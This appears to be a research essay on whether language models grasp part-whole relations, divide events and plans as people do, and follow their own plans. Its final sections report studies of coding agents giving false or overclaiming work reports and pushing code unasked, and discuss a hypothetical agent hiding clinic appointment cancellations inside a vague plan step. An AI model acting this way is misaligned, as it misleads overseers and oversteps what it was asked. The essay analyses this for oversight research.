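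The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The best model reached 92.4% on this stricter measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, which fits the small gain in CounterCount. But the test covers perception in general, so its scores don't measure how well models recognise parts.

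Models from a few months earlier did far worse on tasks that required searching a whole picture systematically. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops or separate connected shapes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, answering 9 of 85 questions correctly (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. With only five questions per task, the scores for individual tasks are imprecise, but the overall gap is very large. All the models ran at their highest reasoning settings, so the failures can't be due to models answering at a glance.

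A model may miss what a part implies even when the part is in plain view. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a photograph of people around a small aircraft. Its access panels are open, which suggests that the people are crew preparing it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the people were visitors. In another photograph, the three models answered that a plough's chains were slack when they were taut and pulling the load. Elorian picked these examples to illustrate its benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. We also can't tell from them whether the models failed to see the open panels or saw them and didn't connect them with the crew's work.

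## How consistent is a language model's knowledge of parts?

A language model can learn from text alone that cars have wheels and birds have wings. To test whether it also understands what "part of" means, researchers ask several questions about the same parts and check whether the answers are consistent. A model that accepts "the wheel is part of the car" should reject "the car is part of the wheel", because two different things can't be parts of each other.

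### Early models and the inside-out egg

Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, built a dataset called ParRoT from 100 everyday things, such as an egg, a tree and a flashlight. For each thing, three crowdworkers sketched how its parts relate, using relations such as "part of", "above", "surrounds" and "requires". The researchers then added statements whose truth or falsity follows logically from the sketches. For example, if a worker drew a tree's trunk above its roots, they added "the roots are below the trunk" as true and "the roots are above the trunk" as false. The resulting dataset has 11,720 true-or-false questions, and the correct answer to 59% of them is "true".

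GPT-3 answered 54% correctly. Macaw, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, answered 59% correctly, about the same as someone who always said "true".

The models also contradicted themselves. GPT-3 accepted both "the yolk surrounds the shell" and "the shell surrounds the yolk". Gu and colleagues looked for contradictions using four rules:

- Symmetry: if x is next to y, then y is next to x.
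- Asymmetry: if x surrounds y, then y does not surround x.
- Inverses: x is above y exactly when y is below x.
- Transitivity: if x is inside y and y is inside z, then x is inside z.

GPT-3 broke a rule in 43% of the cases where one applied, and Macaw in 19%. Macaw's lower figure is misleading because three-quarters of its cases tested transitivity, a rule that a model never breaks if it labels every statement "true". Macaw labelled 58% of the statements "true", and GPT-3 labelled 13%. Macaw broke the asymmetry rule, which a model that labels everything "true" would always break, in 65% of cases, and GPT-3 broke it in 23%.

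The researchers repaired the answers with a constraint solver, a program that finds the best set of answers that breaks no rule. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 that the shell surrounds the yolk and 0.6 that the yolk surrounds the shell. The solver can't accept both, so it rejects the second, in which the model has less confidence. It considers all the statements about an egg together, so confident answers about the egg white can also help it decide between the two.

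The solver removed every contradiction and raised accuracy to 70% for GPT-3 and 79% for Macaw. This improvement shows that the models tended to be more confident in their correct answers. Consistency alone couldn't have raised accuracy, since an egg with its yolk on the outside and its shell in the middle also breaks none of the rules.

Contradictions between crowdworkers affected only 80 of the 11,720 statements. For example, one worker drew a guitar's neck as part of its fingerboard, while another drew the fingerboard as part of the neck. But the workers often drew different relations. For 29 of the 100 things, including the guitar and the bicycle, no relation appeared in all three sketches.

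ParRoT mostly tests knowledge of how parts are arranged. Both models did better on "part of" than on relations such as "above" and "behind", which people rarely write down. The overall scores therefore probably understate the models' knowledge of what is part of what.

### Listing parts and judging them

Proietti and Lenci tested the "part of" relation directly in GPT-4 and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one of them trained for chat. They first asked questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" Whenever a model correctly answered yes, they asked the reverse: "Is the car a part of the wheel?" A model that answers yes whenever two words are related would get the first question right and the second wrong. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly for 69% of the pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

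Proietti and Lenci also asked GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 to list the parts of objects. GPT-4 produced 11,627 parts for 847 objects, an average of about 14 each. They checked around 4,000 of these by hand and judged 97.5% correct. But when they tested GPT-4 on the parts it had listed, it answered both the direct and the reversed question correctly for only 81%. When the test used true-or-false statements instead, it was right on both for 75%. Llama 2 listed parts with 92.9% accuracy but failed at least one of the two questions for most of them.

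Comparing 97.5% with 81% exaggerates the gap, because a model has to be right only once when it lists a part but twice when it judges one. If GPT-4 answered each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get both right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Some failures may also be reasonable, because the models' lists included optional parts, such as a keyboard drawer for a desk. A person might list the drawer but hesitate to call it "a part of the desk", since many desks don't have one.

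Even so, the remaining gap suggests that the two tasks draw on different knowledge. A request to list the parts of a car already specifies which thing is the whole, so a model can do well by producing words that usually go with cars when the car is the whole. To reject "the car is part of the wheel", it has to keep track of which thing contains which. An accurate list of parts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about the part-whole relation. The models also occasionally confused parts with kinds in their lists. When asked for the parts of a temple, they sometimes named actual temples, such as Luxor.

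The gap also matters when one model grades another's output. In *Meronymic Ontology Extraction via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Conia and Rago (2025) used a language model to build part-whole trees from product reviews, placing a strap under a watch, for example. A second language model gave the relations in these trees average ratings between 3.3 and 4.6 out of 5, higher than it gave those from an earlier method. If language models are worse at judging parts than at listing them, such ratings are weak evidence that the trees are correct.

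### Do the prompts cause the gap?

A model might represent parthood well and still answer badly because of the question's wording. Proietti and Lenci accept that a wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of knowledge. In their own results, GPT-4's score on the same parts differed by six percentage points depending on whether the prompts were questions or statements.

They therefore ran a test that needs no instructions. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. They checked whether the two Llama 2 models gave "The wheel is a part of the car" a higher probability than "The car is a part of the wheel". The correct sentence got the higher probability about 75% of the time. For nonsense pairs, such as a zebra and a table, each order got the higher probability about half the time.

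The Llama models did better here than on the prompted questions, so the prompts seem to hide some of their knowledge. They still preferred the wrong sentence for about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with parts, because reversing a sentence also changes which noun comes first, and "The car" may be a more common opening than "The wheel". Proietti and Lenci didn't run this test on GPT-4, so differences in prompting could still explain more of its gap.

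### Is "part of" a direction?

Another approach is to look for the relation in the vectors that represent words. If "part of" were a single direction in embedding space, the step from wheel to car would be parallel to the step from wing to bird. Suppose the vectors are wheel (4, 1), car (4, 3), wing (1, 1) and bird (1, 3). Both steps are then (0, 2), and adding (0, 2) to the vector for any part would give the vector for its whole.

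Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in Llama 2's output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next words. For each relation, they averaged the steps between the words in known pairs. They took the scalar product of each pair's step with the average of the other pairs' steps, and compared the results with those for random pairs of words. Of the 27 relations they studied, including male to female and country to capital, only thing to part didn't appear to have a direction. But they had just 13 pairs for it, such as a bus and its seats.

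Proietti and Lenci repeated the test with 1,742 pairs and found a weak common direction. About 70% of the steps pointed at least slightly the same way, but only 10 to 14% matched the direction better than the best random pair did. They then calculated a separate direction for each of four classes of object. The table gives the average scalar products for the chat model. Random pairs average about 0.

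| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and their parts | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals and their parts | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings and their parts | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds and their parts | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Proietti and Lenci conclude that the model represents "parts of vehicles" and "parts of birds" but no general "part of" relation. The slight overlap between mammals and birds fits this, since both have legs and tails.

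However, the high numbers within each class may partly result from the method. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many of the steps end at the same word. Suppose the vectors for car, wheel and door all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that they have nothing in common. The steps car − wheel and car − door still have a scalar product of 1 and are only 60 degrees apart, because both contain the vector for car. Comparing the results with random pairs doesn't correct for this. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also argues that the right angles Park and his colleagues report between concepts occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Near-right angles between the vehicle and bird directions are therefore poor evidence that the model has a separate idea of parthood for each class.

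A language model could also encode a relation without giving it a single direction. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a more flexible probe, similar to the full quadratic one that Li and colleagues used to find patches on the same object, but with a separate matrix for each relation. With this probe, the direction that marks related words depends on the first word, so the parts of a car and the parts of a bird can lie in different directions. The researchers trained the probe to classify pairs of words as having one of six relations or as "unrelated", and tested it only on words absent from its training.

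The probe's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the F1 of a similar probe trained on random vectors. With Llama 3.1, the best of the three language models, the probe scored 0.27 and 0.21 on the two directions of the part-whole relation, and 0.25 and 0.22 on the two directions of "is a kind of". It therefore recognised parts about as well as kinds, though neither very well.

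The probe was much worse at telling part from whole. After the same correction for chance, it classified a part-whole pair correctly in both orders only 7% of the time, compared with 17 to 18% for kinds. It could have been right in both orders if its "has part" matrix had been the transpose of its "is part of" matrix, because swapping the two words would then have given the same score. A more complex probe might find information that this one missed, but these results support Proietti and Lenci's, in that the models represent an association between parts and wholes more clearly than its direction.

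### Reversal in the models of 2026

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) reports the most recent reversal test, which covers 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

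The test uses dictionary definitions instead of words. Night is the opposite of day in one sense of "day" but part of it in another, and a definition makes clear which sense is meant. Using definitions also stops a model from relying on how often two words appear together. The model reads two definitions, each in any of five languages, and chooses between five relations: opposites, the two directions of "is a kind of" and the two directions of "is part of". It then does the same with the definitions in reverse order. The table gives the average results when the model is given no worked examples.

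| Relation | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Consistent but wrong | Neither right nor consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 50% | 21% | 1% | 28% |
| Kinds | 22% | 39% | 13% | 27% |
| Parts | 3% | 18% | 27% | 52% |

Parts were by far the hardest relation. When the models gave consistent but wrong answers about parts, they called the relation one of kinds in 74% of cases and swapped part and whole in 6%. The best F1 score for parts was 0.18, by GPT-5.6 Terra, or 0.20 after five worked examples. A small classifier using embeddings of the definitions scored 0.31, so the definitions contain useful information about the relation.

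Difficulty with the format can't fully explain these failures. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.72 on both opposites and kinds but only 0.01 on parts. Unfamiliar terminology doesn't seem to be the cause either, because replacing terms such as "meronym" with "is a part of" made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

But the test is much harder than asking whether a wheel is part of a car. A model has to work out what each definition describes, often across two languages, and answer with a single digit without reasoning first. Cao and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how well a person would do. The low scores show that these models don't readily recognise parthood from definitions, but the models may do far better on ordinary questions or when allowed to reason first.

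There seems to be no published test of whether models from 2025 or 2026 can correctly judge the parts they list, as GPT-4 was asked to do, or of whether they treat "part of" as transitive. The older studies didn't test the second question either. Gu and colleagues applied their transitivity rule to "inside" and "above" but not to "part of", Proietti and Lenci left the question for future work, and the study of Llama 3.1 tested transitivity only for kinds.

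People disagree about when a part of a part counts as a part of the whole, so a fair test could use chains with only one kind of part, such as a feather, a wing and a bird. For mixed chains, such as a branch, a tree and a forest, the test could check only whether the model used the same sense of "part" throughout.

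## Do language models divide events and plans as people do?

People divide events into parts, much as they divide objects. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) gives the example of going to a restaurant. When people list what this involves, they mention being seated, looking at the menu and ordering food, each of which has smaller parts. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) distinguishes this hierarchy of parts from a hierarchy of kinds.

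### Where people place the boundaries

To study how people divide events, psychologists show them a film and ask them to press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. Viewers often do this twice, once to mark the boundaries of the largest units that seem natural (coarse boundaries) and once for the smallest (fine boundaries). Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001) used this method in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, and Hard and colleagues cite it among several studies in which the large and small units formed a hierarchy.

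The evidence for a hierarchy is that coarse boundaries tend to coincide with fine ones. Suppose a viewer marks 12 fine boundaries in a two-minute film, each in a different second. A coarse boundary placed at random would fall in the same second as a fine one about 10% of the time. People's boundaries line up better than chance, even when one group marks the coarse units and another the fine ones, according to *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*.

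The number of units people divide an activity into depends on the activity. In *IBES*, a paper on creating instructions from films, viewers divided one film into an average of 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine units and another into 6.1 coarse or 18.1 fine units, so each coarse unit corresponded to about three fine ones.

Viewers agree well about obvious boundaries. In *The limited reach of surprise*, 18 people watched films made up of distinct scenes. At least 11 marked each scene change, and no more than four marked any other moment. These changes were easy to spot because the location changed with each scene. People agree much less about how many boundaries there are. When 205 people listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story, they each marked between 3 and 86 sentence breaks.

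A model could divide events and plans as people do in some respects and not others. Suppose a person divides making lasagne into preparing the sauce, boiling the pasta, assembling the dish and baking it. A model might place its boundaries at the same points but group the small steps into different larger ones. It might also match the whole tree of steps and still get the dependencies between steps wrong. The tree shows that the sauce and the pasta are both parts of the meal, but not that either can be made first or that assembly needs both. So we need to test boundaries, levels and dependencies separately.

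### Do the boundaries match?

Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, tested a version of GPT-3 on transcripts of three audio stories. They asked it to copy each story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for "long" events.

They compared the results with a human consensus, the moments when many listeners pressed the button. Their measure, the Hamming distance, is the share of sentence breaks at which two divisions disagree, so 0 means the divisions are identical. The figures for "Pieman" in the table compare GPT-3 with people hearing the story for the second time.

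| Story | Consensus boundaries | GPT-3's boundaries | Distance | GPT-3's "long" boundaries | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman" | 20 | 23 | 0.245 | 14 | 0.191 |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 43 | 88 | 0.250 | 59 | 0.193 |
| "Tunnel Under the World" | 30 | 139 | 0.264 | 76 | 0.168 |

In all six cases, GPT-3's divisions were significantly closer to the consensus than divisions with the same number of boundaries in shuffled positions. For "Monkey in the Middle", GPT-3's divisions were also closer than the average listener's (0.249 compared with 0.302). For the second hearing of "Pieman", the difference between GPT-3 and the average listener was not significant.

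The comparison with the average listener is weaker than it looks, because the Hamming distance favours marking few boundaries. The reported distances for "Pieman" fit a story with 94 sentence breaks. If so, GPT-3, which missed 10 of the 20 consensus boundaries and added 13, has a distance of 23/94, or 0.245. Marking no boundaries would give 20/94, or 0.213, which is better than both GPT-3 and the average listener, who scored 0.252. The listener who marked the most boundaries, 72, must have scored at least 0.55, and such listeners raise the human average.

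The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the number of boundaries the same. GPT-3 found ten of the 20 consensus boundaries in "Pieman", compared with about five expected by chance. This is good evidence that it placed boundaries partly where people do.

Michelmann and colleagues also compared the probability GPT-3 gave to a new line at each moment with the share of listeners who pressed the button. The correlation was 0.36 for the second hearing of "Pieman" but only 0.09 for "Monkey in the Middle". The conditions differed, since people heard the speaker's pauses and intonation, while GPT-3 could read ahead before placing a boundary.

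In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0. They used three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*. Twenty people marked the large events on paper, and each model divided every passage 20 times at each of three levels of randomness.

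At the two lower levels, GPT-4 marked about as many boundaries as people did. Individual readers' boundaries generally matched GPT-4's better than other readers'. Panela and colleagues measured this with a correlation, so GPT-4 couldn't do well just by marking few boundaries. LLaMA 3.0 marked too many boundaries and matched the readers less well than the readers matched one another.

They then gave 11 other people copies with marks at GPT-4's boundaries and near the middle of its events. These readers were fairly confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real, but on average they were undecided about the marks in the middle and didn't clearly reject them. Another reason for caution is that the memoir appeared in 2016, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training with its original paragraph breaks, which the researchers had removed from the readers' copies.

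Both studies used models that are now old, and there seems to be no comparable test of models from 2026. The results suggest that GPT-4 could already identify the main boundaries that people see in a story.

### Do the levels match?

Neither study tested whether a model's small events fit inside its large ones as people's do. GPT-3 marked 23 boundaries in "Pieman", but only 14 when asked for long events. If all 14 were among the original 23, the small events would fit inside the large ones, but Michelmann and colleagues don't report how many were. Panela and colleagues had readers practise marking both small and large events, but the main experiment used only large ones.

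A direct test would ask people and a model to divide the same story at both a coarse and a fine level. It would check whether each of the model's coarse boundaries is also a fine boundary, and then whether the model groups the same small events together as people do. The second check is necessary because a model's events could nest perfectly but be grouped in ways no person would recognise.

Another approach, subevent detection, is to determine whether one event mentioned in a text is part of another. *MAVEN-ERE* (2022), a large collection of labelled texts, defines a subevent as a component of another event that also falls within its time and place. A wedding in a besieged city falls within the time and place of the siege, but it isn't a subevent because it isn't a component of the siege.

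*MAVEN-ERE* compares its size with that of three earlier collections. The last column of the table gives the number of subevent relations per event mention.

| Collection | Documents | Event mentions | Subevent relations | Relations per 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community | 100 | 3,919 | 4,586 | 117 |
| HiEve | 100 | 3,185 | 3,648 | 115 |
| RED | 95 | 8,731 | 729 | 8 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 4,480 | 112,276 | 15,841 | 14 |

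The rate is about 14 times as high in the first collection as in RED. Some of this may come from the choice of texts, but a difference this large suggests that the annotators also followed different rules about what to label or how to count it. A model's score on one collection would therefore partly reflect how well it had learned that collection's rules, so it wouldn't be a general measure of whether the model divides events as people do.

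The boundaries between segments of a text can also help identify which events are parts of larger ones, and vice versa. *Learning Constraints and Descriptive Segmentation for Subevent Detection* (2021) describes a network that learned to detect subevents, to predict segment boundaries, and to apply constraints linking the two tasks. Because the network trained on human labels for this purpose, the result doesn't show whether a general language model divides events in the same way without such training.

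### Are the dependencies right?

There is much more evidence about dependencies. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used 57 recipes whose steps people had linked in a graph. An arrow from one step to another means the first must come before the second. If no path of arrows connects two steps, they can happen in either order.

The main test has 2,840 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one step must happen before another. Half of the correct answers are yes. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for dependent pairs of steps and one for independent pairs. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

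| Model | Answer only | Answer followed by an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.73 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.80.

Most models found too many dependencies between recipe steps. When GPT-4o gave only an answer, it correctly judged 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones. Lal and colleagues suspected that models were using the order of the steps as a shortcut, so they swapped pairs of independent steps and asked the same questions again. The correct answers hadn't changed, but GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time, which supports their suspicion.

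The models were also inconsistent when the researchers reworded a question without changing the recipe. For example, asking whether step 3 must happen before step 8 is the same as asking whether step 8 must happen after step 3. Even o1-preview, the most consistent model, gave matching answers to such pairs of questions only 85% of the time.

Lal and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-4o and attributed 40% of them to chains of dependencies. In a recipe for shortcakes, for example, the cook can't cool the cakes before baking them and can't bake them before mixing the flour. But a model failed to apply transitivity and answered that cooling the cakes did not depend on mixing the flour.

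Explanations don't reliably expose these mistakes. People rated GPT-4o's explanations 3.84 out of 5 on average, or 2.93 when every explanation of a wrong answer was counted as zero. If GPT-4o was right about 71% of the time in this sample, as it was in the full test, its explanations averaged about 4.1 for right answers and 3.1 for wrong ones. A reader would find the wrong answers somewhat less convincing, but often wouldn't reject them.

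A newer test uses 300 Italian recipes with a photograph for each step. In *MATEO*, Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026) asked models whether one step had to come before another, had to come after it or was independent of it. They asked again with the two steps reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

GPT-5.1 reached 74% with text, images and a prompt to check its own reasoning, although the researchers tested it on only a fifth of the test set. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best open model without further training, reached 68%. The much smaller InternVL3.5-8B reached 69% after fine-tuning on other recipes from the collection.

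The 74% isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 0.80. *MATEO* has a stricter consistency rule, but its dependent pairs are all linked by a single arrow, so it avoids the chains that caused many of GPT-4o's errors. The tendency to find too many dependencies seems correctable. GPT-5.1's F1 score for independent pairs was 0.39 with only the basic questions. When the model was prompted to reason about what each step required and produced, the score rose to 0.87, higher than its score for either kind of dependent pair.

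People find this task hard too. Roccabruna and colleagues accepted only annotators who scored at least 65% on two test recipes, and about three-quarters of an initial group of 25 workers would have failed. The models were scored differently, so we can't tell from this whether GPT-5.1 does better or worse than a typical person. But "as people do" is an unclear standard for dependencies, since untrained people often disagree with the reference answers.

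Results are better for software tools, where one tool may need another's output. In *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge* (2025), models looked for such dependencies in the tools' documentation. GPT-4o found 80.5% of the 1,500 true dependencies, and 90.7% of those it reported were correct. Claude 4 found 88.1%, but only 79.9% of those it reported were correct. A plan that misses a dependency may run a tool before its input exists, while an invented dependency may only cause an unnecessary wait.

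Carrying out steps in the right order is a separate skill. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can follow instructions for cleaning data when the order of operations affects the result. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 14.0% of one set of these tasks. Changing the order sharply reduced exact success even when the overall improvement in the data stayed about the same, so a result could look reasonable without matching what the instructions required. Some of these failures may come from errors in individual operations rather than from getting their order wrong.

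### How agents divide tasks and whether they follow their plans

An agent, a model that takes actions to complete a task, often has to divide its own work, though its designer may decide much of the division in advance. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a prompt for ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. The prompt requires the agent to divide a task into at least two subgoals, such as finding an object and bringing it to the right place, and to order them by dependency. The agent then labels each subgoal as a single action or something to divide further.

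The prompt also sets the maximum number of levels, and the game's list of permitted actions determines where division stops. The agent chooses only the levels in between. If its tree resembles a person's, this may be partly because a person specified its top and bottom.

No published study seems to compare the boundaries, levels and dependencies that people and agents produce when they break down the same long task. The method in *IBES* would be a good starting point. Its participants divided a film into instructions as well as into coarse and fine events, so the researchers could compare the steps people write with the events they see. Adding a model's instructions for the same activity would show whether its steps resemble people's coarse events, their fine events or neither.

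Even if an agent's stated steps matched a person's, the agent might not follow them. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that uses a language model to fix software problems, across four models and eight variations of the plan. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. The standard plan helped them fix more problems, though they did worse with a poor plan than with none. Periodic reminders could reduce departures from the standard plan.

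The researchers wrote these plans, so the results are about following instructions, not about whether agents report their own intentions accurately. But they show that a plan can influence an agent's behaviour without fully determining it, so someone who reads the plan can't assume that the agent will carry out every step, or that it will do nothing else.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) presents a way to check an agent's actions against its own plan. A language model finds the plan in the sections of the record labelled as the plan, then looks for evidence that the agent carried out each step. Its instructions forbid it to fill gaps in the plan from the agent's actions. Without this rule, the model could reconstruct a plan from those actions and conclude that the agent had followed it perfectly. In one example of a failure, an agent gave its final answer before completing the investigation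 its plan called for.

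## Must a model share its overseers' division into parts?

Someone who reads an agent's plan sees only the steps that the plan lists. One argument that the agent should divide its work as its overseers do has three premises:

1. An overseer judges a plan from the model's description of it.
2. A description names some parts of the plan and leaves other parts inside them.
3. The model's own division determines which parts it names.

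If all three hold, a larger step may hide something the overseer would have judged separately. The overseer therefore needs either a model that divides plans as the overseer does or a way to detect the difference.

### A mismatch without a lie

In a hypothetical example, a clinic asks an agent to move its appointments to a new computer system, and the agent proposes four steps: prepare the old system, copy the records, check the copies, and switch the staff over. The manager approves the plan, taking "prepare the old system" to mean making a backup and pausing new bookings. The agent does both, but it also cancels every appointment that the patient hasn't confirmed, because it considers this part of preparing the system.

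Nothing in the plan was false. But the manager would have listed the cancellations as a separate step, and would have rejected it.

The patients could have lost their appointments for other reasons. The agent might not have known that the old system cancels unconfirmed appointments when someone pauses bookings. Or it might have expected the manager to object and chosen a vague description on purpose. A follow-up question would work differently in each case.

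| Cause | Does the agent expect the cancellations? | Its answer to "What does preparing include?" | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different division | yes | mentions them | asking for smaller steps |
| Ignorance | no | omits them | a trial on a copy of the system |
| Deceit | yes | omits or disguises them | an independent check of its actions |

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of these has happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked a coding agent for a couple of small changes. The agent made them, then also committed them (recorded them in the project's history) and pushed them (uploaded them to a shared copy). The user had wanted it to ask first. Perhaps the agent counted uploading as part of making a change, as some programmers would, or it may not have considered whether to ask.

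False reports are easier to identify. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the agents' work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One claim they describe is false however anyone divides the work. The agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

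In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The task treated each file as something to read, so the omissions can't easily be explained by agents dividing the work differently from their overseers. Both studies are good evidence that agents' reports are unreliable, but neither measures how often an honest agent and its overseer divide the work differently.

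### Do the premises hold?

Overseers can inspect individual actions, so they don't have to rely on descriptions. In practice, they seem to scrutinise plans more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably for routine commands, though, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

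The premise about descriptions has stronger support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,115 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. The agents took a median of 59 actions per session and made a median of four claims in their final reports. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "updated the booking form" would count as mentioning one action even if it covered ten edits. The remaining 90.6% therefore includes actions that a report left out and actions inside a larger part that it named, and the reader doesn't see the individual actions in either case.

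A model may not have a single division of its own. In 535 sessions, agents wrote both a task list and a prose plan, and the steps in the two matched poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275. The task lists usually followed the user's request, while the prose plans, which agents wrote after reading the code, followed the code. Some of the mismatch is measurement error, because about 19% of the steps that a language model extracted from the prose weren't there. The two plans may also have covered different stretches of work. Still, the same agent can evidently divide a job in more than one way, depending on when it writes and in what format. The clinic's manager might have gotten a more useful division just by asking for one.

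The argument's conclusion also requires more than an overseer needs. If the agent lists "copy the records" and the manager would have separated appointments from patient files, the difference probably does no harm. The manager needs the plan to list separately anything she would want to approve or reject separately. A model could meet this narrower requirement while dividing everything else in its own way.

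### Reasons to expect agreement

Language models learn from recipes, manuals and project plans that people have already divided into steps. This may help explain why GPT-4 found many of the event boundaries that readers mark. Image models can learn human concepts too. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that a network trained to predict English captions has to understand pictures in terms of the concepts English uses. But people use "prepare" for many activities, so learning the word doesn't settle what preparing a particular system includes.

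John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect agreement even without shared training data. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
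- Convergence: many different kinds of mind or machine learn approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. On this view, a good part is one whose effects on everything else can be summarized briefly.

Under this hypothesis, an agent in the clinic example has a reason to represent the cancellations separately only if it considers the patients as well as the move. "The old system is ready" may be all the information about the preparation that matters for the later steps of the move, but the cancellations matter for the patients, so a summary that serves both must mention them.

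Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more precise result about when one agent's concept must be available to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a hidden variable to explain how the observations are related. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the variable explains everything that connects them.
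- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Alice's variable is then a function of any variable Bob could use that satisfies mediation. This is because Alice's variable can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable.

For example, suppose two patches of a car door have the same paint colour, but the scratches on one are unrelated to those on the other. The colour is a natural latent. Bob might use "the colour and the scratches on the first patch", but this still tells him the colour. If Alice's concept included those scratches, she would lose the guarantee, because Bob might use the colour alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents provide the guarantee, and that it holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

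However, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂, so it can't show that two agents will divide the world in the same way. It also guarantees only that Bob has the information, not that he will mention it. For example, the clinic's agent knew that it was cancelling appointments but didn't list the cancellations.

### Reasons to doubt it

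The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that useful concepts depend on goals. In its example, two systems see the same 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels and can change any pixel's colour. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square. If both need short programs, the first should learn to divide the grid into halves and the second into a rim and a square. These divisions cut across each other, since each half contains eight of the square's 16 pixels.

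This is a thought experiment, and a commenter disputes its relevance. The commenter accepts that a failure to converge across different goals would count against the hypothesis, but only if those goals require fairly general abilities, because a system with a narrow goal may use only some of the natural concepts. This defence of the hypothesis is reasonable, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, because an agent with general abilities may still plan a narrow task using only the concepts that task requires.

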